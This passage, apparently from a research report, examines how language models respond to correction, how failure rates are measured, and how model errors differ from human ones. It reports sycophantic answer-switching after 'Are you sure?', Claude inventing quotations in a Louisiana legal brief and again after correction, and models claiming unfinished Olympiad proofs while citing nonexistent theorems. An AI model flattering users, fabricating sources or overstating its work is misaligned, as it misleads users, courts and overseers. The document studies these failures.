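If DeepSeek's model first gets 950 of 1,000 problems right, asking it "Are you sure?" makes it abandon about 412 right answers and fix at most 35 of the 50 wrong ones, which lowers its accuracy from 95% to about 57%. For a model that starts at 95%, the question helps only if the model fixes wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons right ones. Even Claude's accuracy fell slightly, from 98% to 97%.

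The same challenge can help when most first answers are wrong. On the problems with no answer, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 18% to 54% and Claude's from 42% to 48%, averaged over the three follow-ups, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore reasonable when an answer seems doubtful, but not as a routine check on every answer.

The figures for DeepSeek and Mistral are rough. An appendix puts DeepSeek's accuracy after the follow-ups at 37%, well below what the share of right answers it kept would imply, and Mistral's figures have the same mismatch. The scoring program also looked for a number in a marked box, so it might have counted a reply that said only "Yes, I'm sure" as wrong.

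Tsui tested this DeepSeek model too and found almost no blind spot, between −5% and 11% on the three sets of problems. But all of Tsui's problems contained an error, so a model that revised every answer would also have done well. The results of Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that some of DeepSeek's success may come from a tendency to revise answers whether or not they are wrong.

Suggesting a specific wrong answer, 36, had a different effect. GPT-4o was no more likely to answer 36 after the user proposed it. Claude rarely accepted it on problems that have an answer, but on those without one it answered 36 in 1,127 of 2,600 cases. This is partly defensible, since a user who proposes a number for a problem with a missing fact might know that fact. But Claude could have said that 36 would be right only under some further assumption, instead of giving it as the answer.

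A model that can't tell whether its answer is right will keep some wrong answers if it is reluctant to change them, and give up some right ones if it changes them easily. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two models here that most people will recognise, date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

### Why the error comes back

One reason mistakes return after correction is that the wrong answer stays in the conversation. A model reads the whole exchange before each reply, including its own earlier replies, and pretraining has taught it to continue text consistently with what came before. Within a single answer, this can lead a model to justify a hasty first word. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested whether the effect also carries over from one reply to the next.

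The researchers gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached. At each turn the user named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. They marked a turn as right if the model had added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

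Accuracy fell as the share of wrong replies in the history rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect on turn 100 when every earlier reply was right, so the length of the conversation alone doesn't explain the drop. These models also got worse as the errors in their history increased, so their size didn't prevent self-conditioning.

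With reasoning on, Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when all earlier replies were wrong as when all were right. The researchers suggest two reasons. Training that rewards correct results may weaken a model's tendency to continue a text as it began. The software also removes the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the model works out each turn afresh, and its reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The second reason may not apply to corrections, because a model has to read a faulty proof or brief to revise it, whereas it can add a number to a total without looking at its old mistakes.

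Early assumptions can persist in the same way. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, divided complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, and the user mentions only at the end that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The natural answer is 3 hours before that last message and 5 hours after it, because 8 snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12. A model that answered early has to give up its unstated assumption that snowballs don't melt.

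The 15 models Laban and Hayashi tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 90% when they received the whole instruction at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. (The paper's abstract gives the average drop as 39%, which is larger than those two averages imply.) In the longer conversations, the models could make several attempts, and a conversation counted as a success as soon as one was right. Their best runs were only a little worse than with the whole instruction, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew a great deal. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to propose full solutions too soon, fill in missing details with wrong guesses, and then rely too heavily on those first attempts.

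These users were adding information, not complaining about an error, so the study is only indirect evidence about correction. The explanation is also disputed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models could do these tasks but misread what the user wanted, and they report that a method aimed at these misreadings recovered much of the lost performance. On either explanation, a model can keep an early misreading even after the user sends a message that should have corrected it.

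A third possible cause is what training rewards. "You're right, I apologise" takes one sentence and suits almost any complaint, while fixing the mistake may require the model to find every step that used the false claim. Someone comparing two replies can see at a glance which one accepts the criticism, but has to redo the work to see which one fixed the problem. If people or reward models judge replies by whether they accept the criticism, training will improve the apology faster than the repair. This is an inference from how the training works, and none of these studies measured it. Tsui has better evidence for a related point, that the people who write and rate answers for training favour polished replies over ones that contain a mistake and its correction. In five common collections of training examples for ordinary models, the typical example contained no word such as "wait" or "however"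 that might introduce a correction. In one collection made from reasoning models' output, the typical example contained 170 such words.

Tsui also found signs that models process the same words differently depending on whether they appear in the user's message or the model's own reply. In two small open models, the internal activity at the end of an error differed consistently between the two cases. Pushing the activity towards the user-message pattern made the models correct more of their own errors, even on other kinds of problems. At the strongest setting, one model occasionally wrote the marker that opens its own turn before correcting itself, as if it were replying to somebody else.

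Correcting a model doesn't change its parameters, which stay fixed while people use it. The correction has an effect only while it is in the text given to the model, so the same question can produce the same error in a new conversation. Some products save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. A correction can carry over this way if the software saves it and retrieves it when it is relevant. Developers can also train a later model on old conversations that include corrections.

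### A corrected brief in Louisiana

In *Herbert Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, a personal injury case in Louisiana, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief asking the court to exclude certain evidence. The judge, Edwards (2026), looked up the precedents and found seven quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited for them.

The decisions were real, which made the false quotations easy to miss. Two of the quotations nearly matched the court's wording, but one had "policy" instead of "purpose" and the other had "tortfeasor" instead of "defendant". A third, "consequential fact", appeared nowhere in the decision, and the page cited for it was about sanctions.

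In May, the judge fined one of the lawyers $1,000. According to extracts from the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), the lawyer explained that Claude had written the brief and that a law clerk had found invented quotations in the draft. He pointed out the errors the clerk had found to Claude, left it to correct them, and filed the second version without reading it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) adds that the judge also ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

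This is probably the third situation in the table above, in which the user says what is wrong. But the published record doesn't include the lawyer's prompts or the first draft, and it doesn't show which version of Claude was used or whether it could look up the decisions. Without the text of the decisions, Claude could have removed a false quotation but couldn't have reliably replaced it with a true one. It is also unclear how the seven false quotations relate to the ones the clerk found. Claude could have left old quotations alone, reworded them or invented new ones, and only the first two would be recurrences. The judge wrote that Claude "just made up more stuff", which suggests new inventions, but he was relying on the lawyer's account.

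Mealey's (2026), in *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm*, reports that Lowe's, the opposing party, also accused the whole firm of an "unchecked habit" of misstating the law and misquoting. One of the lawyers asked the court to ignore the allegation. Whether or not it is true, the case can't be used to estimate any rate, because nobody counts the briefs that Claude corrected properly. The case most clearly shows a failure of procedure, because the clerk's check worked on the first draft but nobody repeated it on the second.

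### What helps

The most dependable remedy is information from outside the model. In the Louisiana case, searching each decision for the quoted words would have exposed all seven inaccurate quotations, including the two that were one word off. The lawyer has since promised that "a human with a law degree" will check every citation and quotation before filing. An outside source can also help the model correct its mistake because, unlike the question "Are you sure?", it supplies the right answer. Official records helped when Rao and Callison-Burch had models revise their references.

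A check has to cover the whole new version, not only the lines the user complained about. In the share-price example, a user who checked only the corrected figure would have found £75 and been satisfied.

A fresh context can also help because it removes the errors that the model would otherwise build on. In the running-total test, removing the earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, whereas telling them to verify their answers did not fully solve it. A user can do this by opening a new conversation and putting the correction in the first message, along with everything else the model needs. The results of Laban and Hayashi also support giving the full instruction at once. However, the model loses whatever was useful in the old conversation, and it can repeat the original mistake if the user leaves out the correction.

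Tsui suggests passing one model's output to another as outside text, so that the second treats any errors as someone else's. Some harnesses already do this. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own real errors, so the method may not help much when both models are the same and neither has new information.

One of Tsui's remedies, which needs no training, is to add the word "Wait" after the error in a model's reply. This cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 79.3% of the planted errors, up from 4.5%. Most chat products don't let users write into the model's reply, so this is mainly useful to developers. It also needs testing on correct answers, because "Wait" might make a model doubt correct steps too.

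Training on corrected errors has a similar effect and doesn't require anyone to intervene. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included mistakes and their corrections. The table compares the resulting model with the original and with a version that DeepSeek trained on about 600,000 examples of reasoning.

| Blind spot | Trivial questions | School word problems | Harder mathematics |
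|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 97% | 89% |
| After 5,306 examples | 9% | 35% | 21% |
| DeepSeek's version | 49% | 13% | 0.5% |

Fewer than 2% of Tsui's training examples were about mathematics, yet the blind spot shrank on mathematics problems. The model therefore seems to have learned a general habit of rechecking its work rather than a set of facts. There is no obvious explanation for why DeepSeek's far larger training helped less on trivial questions than Tsui's small one did.

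A model with a small blind spot, which corrects its own errors almost as often as a user's, can still fail to correct most of both. On the harder mathematics, Tsui's trained model corrected 23% of the errors in its own replies and 30% of those in the user's message.

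## How is a failure profile measured and recorded?

A screenshot of a chatbot recommending a walk to the car wash shows only that the error can happen. Repeated runs and paired questions were needed to show how often it happens and whether a right answer takes the need for the car into account.

### From an anecdote to a measured pattern

A tester first has to record exactly which model gave the answer. A product name isn't enough, because a company can change the model behind it, and the same model can behave differently at another setting. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models on puzzles adapted from psychology and listed the identifier used to call each one, its reasoning settings and the number of runs. The GPT-5 it tested is the version dated 7 August 2025, at medium reasoning effort. The identifier for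 Claude Sonnet 4 has no date, so someone repeating the test can be less sure of getting the same model.

The next step is to change one thing and keep everything else the same, as Nezhurina and colleagues did with the numbers in the Alice puzzle. Haznitrama and colleagues changed only the form of the answer. They gave models 200 character-string puzzles and asked them either to choose the missing string from eight options or to write it themselves. GPT-5's score rose from 54% with options to 60.5% without them, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56% to 38.5%, so the format changed which model scored higher.

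The tester also needs to state the scoring rule before looking at the answers. A written string could be right without matching the expected one, so a program accepted any string that obeyed all the rules of the puzzle. A stricter rule would have produced more errors from the same answers, just as different matching rules changed the rate of invented citations. If the tester publishes the full transcripts, other people can apply a different rule and see how much the results change.

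### How many runs are enough?

One failure in one run shows that a model can fail, but it gives almost no information about how often. The 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

Repeated successes are stronger evidence, though weaker than people tend to expect. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence. If 100 runs all succeed, that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, unless there are very few runs.

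| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

In the car-wash trial, five models chose driving in all ten runs, but any of them might still choose walking a quarter of the time. GPT-5 was right in 7 of its 10 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate between 35% and 93%. Ten runs can still be enough to detect a large difference between models. GPT-5.1 was never right, and if it had the same success rate as GPT-5, a split as uneven as 7 to 0 would occur only about 3 times in 1,000.

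This arithmetic requires independent runs. Many models have a *temperature* setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. At a temperature of 0, the software picks the most likely token, so 100 runs of one question may produce the same answer 100 times and give little more information than one run. Repeating one question also doesn't show how the model performs on others. Suppose a tester asks 20 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 answers then carry about as much information about the model's overall error rate as 36 independent ones (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The tester would learn more from 200 different questions, unless the aim is to see whether particular errors repeat.

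### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Two models with the same error rate can differ in whether they make the same mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by asking each question many times in separate conversations and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It ranges from 0, where all the error repeats from run to run, to 1, where all of it is scatter.

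One version of their method treats an answer to a multiple-choice question as a list, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and adds up the squared differences between this list and the one for the correct answer. Suppose two solvers each answer ten four-option questions many times. Solver C is always right on seven questions and always picks the same wrong option on each of the other three. Solver D is right in 70% of runs on every question and picks each wrong option in 10%.

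| Average per question | Solver C | Solver D |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 30% |
| Bias² | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.48 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.8 |

Solver D's average answer is the list 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, which gives a squared bias of 0.3² + 3 × 0.1², or 0.12. Asking each question many times and taking the most common answer would remove nearly all of Solver D's errors but none of Solver C's. A single run of the test couldn't distinguish the two solvers, because both would typically get about three questions wrong.

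In the ten-run car-wash trial, GPT-5.1's error was all bias, since it chose walking every time. GPT-5's was 70% variance.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science questions and repairs to real software. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer. Even on a single question, a model's longer attempts varied more than its shorter ones but were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were no more consistent than the smaller models' and sometimes less so, although that trend was noisy. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each science question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged.

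These models are from 2025. Part of the scatter may come from the prompts, because the researchers also varied the worked examples before each multiple-choice question. A model sensitive to those examples would look incoherent even if it always gave the same answer to the same prompt. The method also needs a known right answer, which makes it hard to apply to a legal brief.

### Failing the task or misreading it

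A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability being tested or because it can't read the question. Haznitrama and colleagues call these *cognitive failures* and *grounding failures*, and they designed a test battery, NeuroCognition, to separate them. It adapts three tests that psychologists use on people, including one in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern and one in which the solver sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning.

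The third is a search for a token in a set of boxes. When the solver finds the token, it moves to a box that hasn't held it yet, until it has been in all of them. The easy version has eight boxes, one token and a limit of 64 guesses, and the hard version has 12 boxes and two tokens. The models see all their earlier moves, so they don't have to remember anything, but they do have to work out which boxes are still worth opening. The score is

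(tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors / valid guesses)

A solver that finds everything in 25 valid guesses, five of them avoidable errors, scores 0.8. Avoidable errors include opening a box already known to be empty and naming a box that doesn't exist. The score combines these two kinds of failure, so the tester has to look at the errors separately. The figures below are averages over three runs.

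| Model and version of the test | Score with text | Score with images | Main fault with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, easy | 1.00 | 0.01 | 51 of 64 guesses named a box that does not exist |
| GLM 4.6V, easy | 1.00 | 0.00 | 63 of 64 replies contained no readable answer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hard | 0.98 | 0.62 | 35 of 97 guesses chose a box that could no longer hold a token |

Grok 4.1 Fast kept perfect track of where it had searched when the boxes had numbers. With images, it mostly pointed at places where there was no box. Its problem was reading the picture, so more practice at keeping track of boxes would be the wrong remedy. Someone who saw only the image scores would wrongly conclude that it can't keep track of where it has searched.

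Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures are harder to diagnose. It almost never named a box that didn't exist, and Haznitrama and colleagues classify its main fault as cognitive. Yet it made no cognitive errors in the text version, so it may have misread what the images showed about its earlier moves. The type of error is therefore not enough for a diagnosis. Comparing the text and image versions gives better evidence, though it is still rough with so few runs. On the easy image version, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38.

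### The jaggedness profile

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a standard way to record where a model is strong and weak compared with people. The tester first chooses whether the profile will cover cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the tasks people actually use models for. A list of abilities is short and stable, but success at a memory test may not predict success at a job. Skills are easier for users to interpret, though one catalogue of them has about 14,000 entries. A list based on actual use would suit policymakers, but it always lags behind current use.

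The tester then converts each result into the number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Any value beyond a limit, such as 3 or −3, counts as that limit, so that one superhuman result doesn't swamp the rest. The *z* values together make up the jaggedness profile. The *jaggedness index*, *J*, is their standard deviation:

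*J* = √( (1/*N*) × Σ(*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² )

where *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average of the *z* values. Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, which is marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | |
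| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, *z* = 1.99 | 41%, *z* = −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, *z* = 2.29 | 75%, *z* = 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, *J* is half the gap between the *z* values. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2. The newer model's index is 0.60 lower, mainly because it improved so much on the visual puzzles.

The choice of human reference group can change the index a great deal. In this example, the mathematics figures come from people good enough to sit the competition, while the visual figures come from a general population. Most adults would probably score close to zero on the AIME. With ordinary adults as the reference group, Gemini 2.5 Pro would reach the limit of 3 in mathematics and its index would rise to 2.01. Morris and colleagues allow either ordinary adults or experts as the reference group, depending on the purpose. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026),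 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* uses a "well-educated adult" and gives GPT-5 an overall score of 57% on that basis.

The sample also has to be large. Haznitrama and colleagues gave the box and card tests to 11 people, all aged 18 to 29. With 11 people, uncertainty about the human standard deviation alone means a calculated *z* of 2 could have a true value anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.9.

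*J* is less informative than the profile it summarizes. It is 0 for a model that is equally bad at everything, and it doesn't show which tasks a model is weak at. A test's maximum score can also distort it. A model with perfect marks on both tests in the table would have *z* values of 2.50 and 1.57, so its index would be 0.47 even though the tests found no weakness.

Morris and colleagues suggest several uses for these measures in safety and governance. A model that is very good at coding but poor at understanding context might carry out a narrow instruction without predicting the harm. But a jagged model may also be unable to complete a complex plan without human help, so improvement in the weakest abilities could be an early warning of dangerous ones. Governments could watch for abilities improving unusually fast, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and prepare defences. The researchers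 also expect jagged models to complement workers and smooth ones to replace them more abruptly. These are hypotheses, and the researchers leave measuring full profiles to later work. A regulator would need the whole profile because a high *J* could mean either more danger or less, depending on which abilities are strongest.

### What can mislead

Even a rare error can produce many genuine screenshots. If a model gets a question wrong once in 1,000 attempts and 50,000 people each ask it once, about 50 of them will get a wrong answer they could post.

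A test can miss a failure if its questions were in the model's training data, as may have happened when Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the original Alice puzzle but not the new version. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private questions, with an independent party checking both the tests and the results. Keeping questions private conflicts with publishing everything, and a tester who sends a private question to a commercial model also sends it to the company. A program that generates new questions avoids much of the problem. The box test creates a new puzzle for each run, so publishing its code does not give away the answers.

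A faulty answer key does more damage as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and a model answers 98% of all the questions correctly. It will appear to make about 69 errors, but about 49 of those will be correct answers. These correct answers will also look like repeated errors, because the model gives the same one every time. Hägele and colleagues assume the key has no mistakes, so their method would count these answers as bias. The unsolvable river crossings in the first version of Apple's study were a fault of this kind.

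Tools and other aids can affect the scores of both models and people. A model that counts letters by running a program hasn't shown that it can count them unaided. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, since companies often don't disclose its parts, but they accept that the result then depends on the harness. They also want people to have the same instructions and tools as the models. In the harder text version of the box test, GPT-5 scored 1.00 and people scored 0.84. People's score rose to 0.97 when they could see their earlier moves, as the models always could.

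Researchers often use a language model as a judge when there are too many answers to read, and its mistakes can swamp the result. If the judge catches 90% of errors but also flags 10% of correct answers, a model with a true error rate of 5% will appear to have one of 14% (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1). A model with twice as many errors will appear to have 18%, so most of the difference between them disappears. Having people mark a random sample of the answers reveals how often the judge is wrong, and the tester can then correct the estimate:

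true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The correction works only if the judge is equally reliable on all the models. Hägele and colleagues avoided the problem by using multiple-choice answers and software tests for their main measurements.

Sorting errors into categories needs a similar check, because one person's "misread the question" may be another's "faulty reasoning". Two people should sort the same errors separately. Their raw agreement can look better than it is, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*, which allows for chance:

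kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters agree on 74 of 100 errors and each puts 80% of them in the larger of two categories, they would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). Kappa is then only 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. Categories this unreliable can't support a claim that one kind of error is more common than another. Ansari sorted the 100 faulty conference references alone, so agreement can't be calculated. In NeuroCognition, a program can identify a guess at a nonexistent box, but someone has to interpret a model's reasoning to decide that the model "over-interpreted" a pattern.

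When a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat a test on it or try a new variant. The old result remains evidence about that model, but it can't show that a current one has the same fault. If the testers kept the transcripts, other researchers can still correct the answer key, replace the judge or have a second person sort the errors. But they can't add runs, so a failure rate based on ten runs will never become more precise.

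## How do these errors differ from human ones?

People also lose track of long calculations, misremember sources and fall for trick questions. To compare their errors with a model's, researchers have to give both the same items and compare which ones each gets wrong as well as their scores, because a person and a model can each get 70% right and have no errors in common.

### Missing the same items

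*Error consistency* measures how much two solvers' failures overlap beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos and colleagues introduced it in 2020. It applies Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters beyond chance, to whether each answer is right or wrong.

Two solvers agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose a person gets 80% of 200 questions right and a model gets 70%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 56% of the questions (0.8 × 0.7) and both wrong on 6% (0.2 × 0.3), so the expected agreement is 62%. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.34. The table shows the number of questions in each group, with the number expected by chance in brackets.

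| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 125 (112) | 35 (48) |
| Person wrong | 15 (28) | 25 (12) |

The person and the model share 25 errors, about twice as many as chance would produce. A kappa of 0 would mean their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and a negative kappa would mean they tend to miss different questions. Kappa can reach 1 only if the two are equally accurate. In this example it can't exceed 0.74, even if the model misses every question the person misses.

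Kappa becomes unstable when both solvers are very good, as the best models now are on many tests. If two solvers each miss four of 200 questions and share none of those errors, kappa is −0.02. One shared error raises it to 0.23. Kappa also ignores what the wrong answers were, so it can be high even when two solvers fail on the same questions for different reasons.

### Do models find the same things hard?

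In word puzzles, difficulty for people and difficulty for models are fairly closely linked. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) describes Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession all lead to *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog, and the Dutch for "lawyer". Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles, and the table shows how models did on puzzles that none, one, two or all three people solved.

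| Model | None (43 puzzles) | One (47) | Two (53) | All three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.5% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

All four models did better on the puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-4.1 still missed about a fifth of the puzzles that all three people solved, and even Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, missed nearly 5% of them with maximum reasoning. Those puzzles accounted for about one in eight of Sol's errors. The accuracy of some of the smallest models hardly varied with human difficulty, mostly because they solved so few puzzles of any kind.

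One likely reason for the link is that familiar words are easier for both people and models. Van Noord and Voors found that both did better when the answer appeared more often in Dutch news text, with correlations of 0.34 for people and 0.45 for models.

On abstract visual puzzles, the link is much weaker. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared people with two open-weight reasoning models on the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The models were Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter at three levels of reasoning effort. Success rates on the puzzles had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and a model, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between one model setting and another.

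Three of the four settings use the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, which explains some of that agreement. But even the two settings that agreed least were more similar to each other than any model setting was to the people.

Questions that are easier for people can also be harder for models. In the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues, models did better on the original riddles than on altered versions that needed no trick, while people showed the opposite pattern. A user who judges how hard a question is for a model by how hard it seems to them may therefore judge reasonably well on vocabulary but badly on an altered version of a famous puzzle.

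### Can anyone tell the errors apart?

A person and a model that fail on different puzzles may still make the same kinds of mistakes. LeGris and colleagues tested this by working out what rule could have led to each wrong answer. They showed a language model a wrong answer and a short program that carries out the puzzle's correct rule, and asked it to change a few lines so that the program would give the wrong answer. Then they ran each altered program and kept the ones that did give that answer.

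In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but fails on the third.

The method found a program for 49% of people's wrong attempts and for 51% to 63% of the models'. The most common fault in both groups was choosing the wrong feature, such as a shape's position when the rule depended on how common the shape was. This accounted for 45% of the human errors that the method could explain and 43% to 64% of the models'. Both groups also tended to use rules simpler than the correct one, and GPT-OSS-120B simplified more when it reasoned less. At high effort, the programs behind its errors were 19% shorter than those the method produced for correct answers, and at low effort they were 29% shorter.

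The researchers then trained classifiers to tell from a program whether a person or a model made the error. The classifiers had an *AUC* of 0.65 to 0.69. AUC here is the chance that a classifier, given one human and one machine error on the same puzzle, ranks the machine's as more machine-like. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

They did somewhat better, at 0.68 to 0.77, with the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B that were less accurate than people. With the two that were more accurate, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, not reliably better than guessing. No single clue identified an error as a model's. Models more often inserted arithmetic, such as doubling a number (10% to 16% of errors, against 5% for people), while people more often left out one drawing or colouring step (12%, against 2% to 9% for models).

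This doesn't yet show that strong models err as people do. The more accurate settings produced fewer errors, which gave the classifiers less to learn from, and the classifiers' only input was how often each operation appeared in a program. The method also explained only about half of the errors, and those it explained were all close to the correct rule. Any mistakes very unlike human ones are probably in the other half. Because the researchers wanted to study misconceptions, they also removed larger grids that differed from the right answer by only one or two cells, since these could be misclicks, which are a very human kind of error.

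People's faulty rules differed from those of most model settings in which examples they fitted. When a person's rule worked for only some of the examples, it worked for the first one or more in 41% of cases and for the last one or more in 17%. People may have settled on a rule early and stopped checking, though puzzle designers may also put the simplest examples first. Of the four model settings, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort showed the same tendency.

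### What comes before a wrong answer

People's speech often shows that they are about to give a wrong answer. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,346 spoken solutions from people thinking aloud as they solved 30 problems, ranging from story problems to open-ended case analyses. They also collected one written solution to each problem from 15 open-weight models. GPT-4.1 scored every solution for 28 features of reasoning, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present). The table gives the average scores for three of these features, adjusted for length.

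| Feature | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Judging overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |

People's wrong solutions were much less coherent than their right ones, while the models' wrong solutions were almost as coherent as their right ones. Someone looking for incoherence would therefore catch far more human errors than model errors.

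A drop in checking is a better clue to a model's errors than to a person's. By the researchers' measure, models put 71% less effort into checking individual steps before wrong answers, and 44% less into judging their overall progress. People also checked less before wrong answers, but the drop was smaller, as the table shows.

People's wrong solutions also contained slightly more doubt, such as "I am not good at this type of problems." It rose from 0.82 to 0.88 on the same scale. Monitoring and control made up 25% of a wrong solution, compared with 17% of a right one, because most other kinds of reasoning were less common in wrong solutions. The models showed no significant change.

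These results don't prove that skipping the checks caused the errors. Models also checked much less on open-ended problems in general. If more of their wrong answers came from those problems, part of the drop would come from the type of problem, not the failure. The comparison is between people's speech and models' writing, and people thinking aloud leave out steps they do automatically. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and the large commercial systems may behave differently.

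### Admitting defeat

The clearest practical difference may be how models and people respond when they have no answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models four attempts at each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and experts marked the proofs. The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven models scored below 5%.

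The models nevertheless almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could not produce a rigorous proof. Petrov and colleagues contrast this with human contestants, who most often fail because they can't find a solution and typically know whether they have one. This description of contestants draws on experience, as the graders had usually been on a national team or in its final selection, but the study did not measure contestants' confidence.

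Models have since become far better at Olympiad problems, but it is less clear that they have become more open about flaws in their solutions. In the First Proof trial of 2026, they disclosed a gap in only some of the failed solutions.

The Dutch word puzzles allow a small direct comparison. Two people attempted the whole test, and Van Noord and Voors classified the wrong answers given by the better of the two and by several models. The figures below leave out answers that turned out to be acceptable alternatives.

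| | Person | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 122 | 175 |
| Left blank | 47 | 7 |
| Wrong answer given | 31 | 18 |
| Share of given answers that were right | 80% | 91% |

The person left 60% of the failed questions blank, so anyone using those answers would have known about most of the failures. Sol left questions blank because it ran out of tokens, usually after returning repeatedly to the same few candidate answers, rather than because it decided to abstain. A blank is useful to the user whatever caused it, but with a larger token allowance Sol might have given wrong answers to some of the questions it left blank.

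This comparison includes only one person, and the prompt asked the models for just the word, which gave them little encouragement to decline. Sol also gave fewer wrong answers than the person did. The person was better at showing which questions they had got wrong, but a user who had to check every doubtful answer might still prefer Sol.

Citation errors differ in the same way. People produced untraceable references before chatbots existed, but many of those referred to real works. At the Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems and lemmas that apparently did not exist, mostly on problems it was failing to solve. On the sixth problem, all four attempts included sources that the graders could not find. A contestant who was stuck would have left a gap in the proof, which a grader can see.

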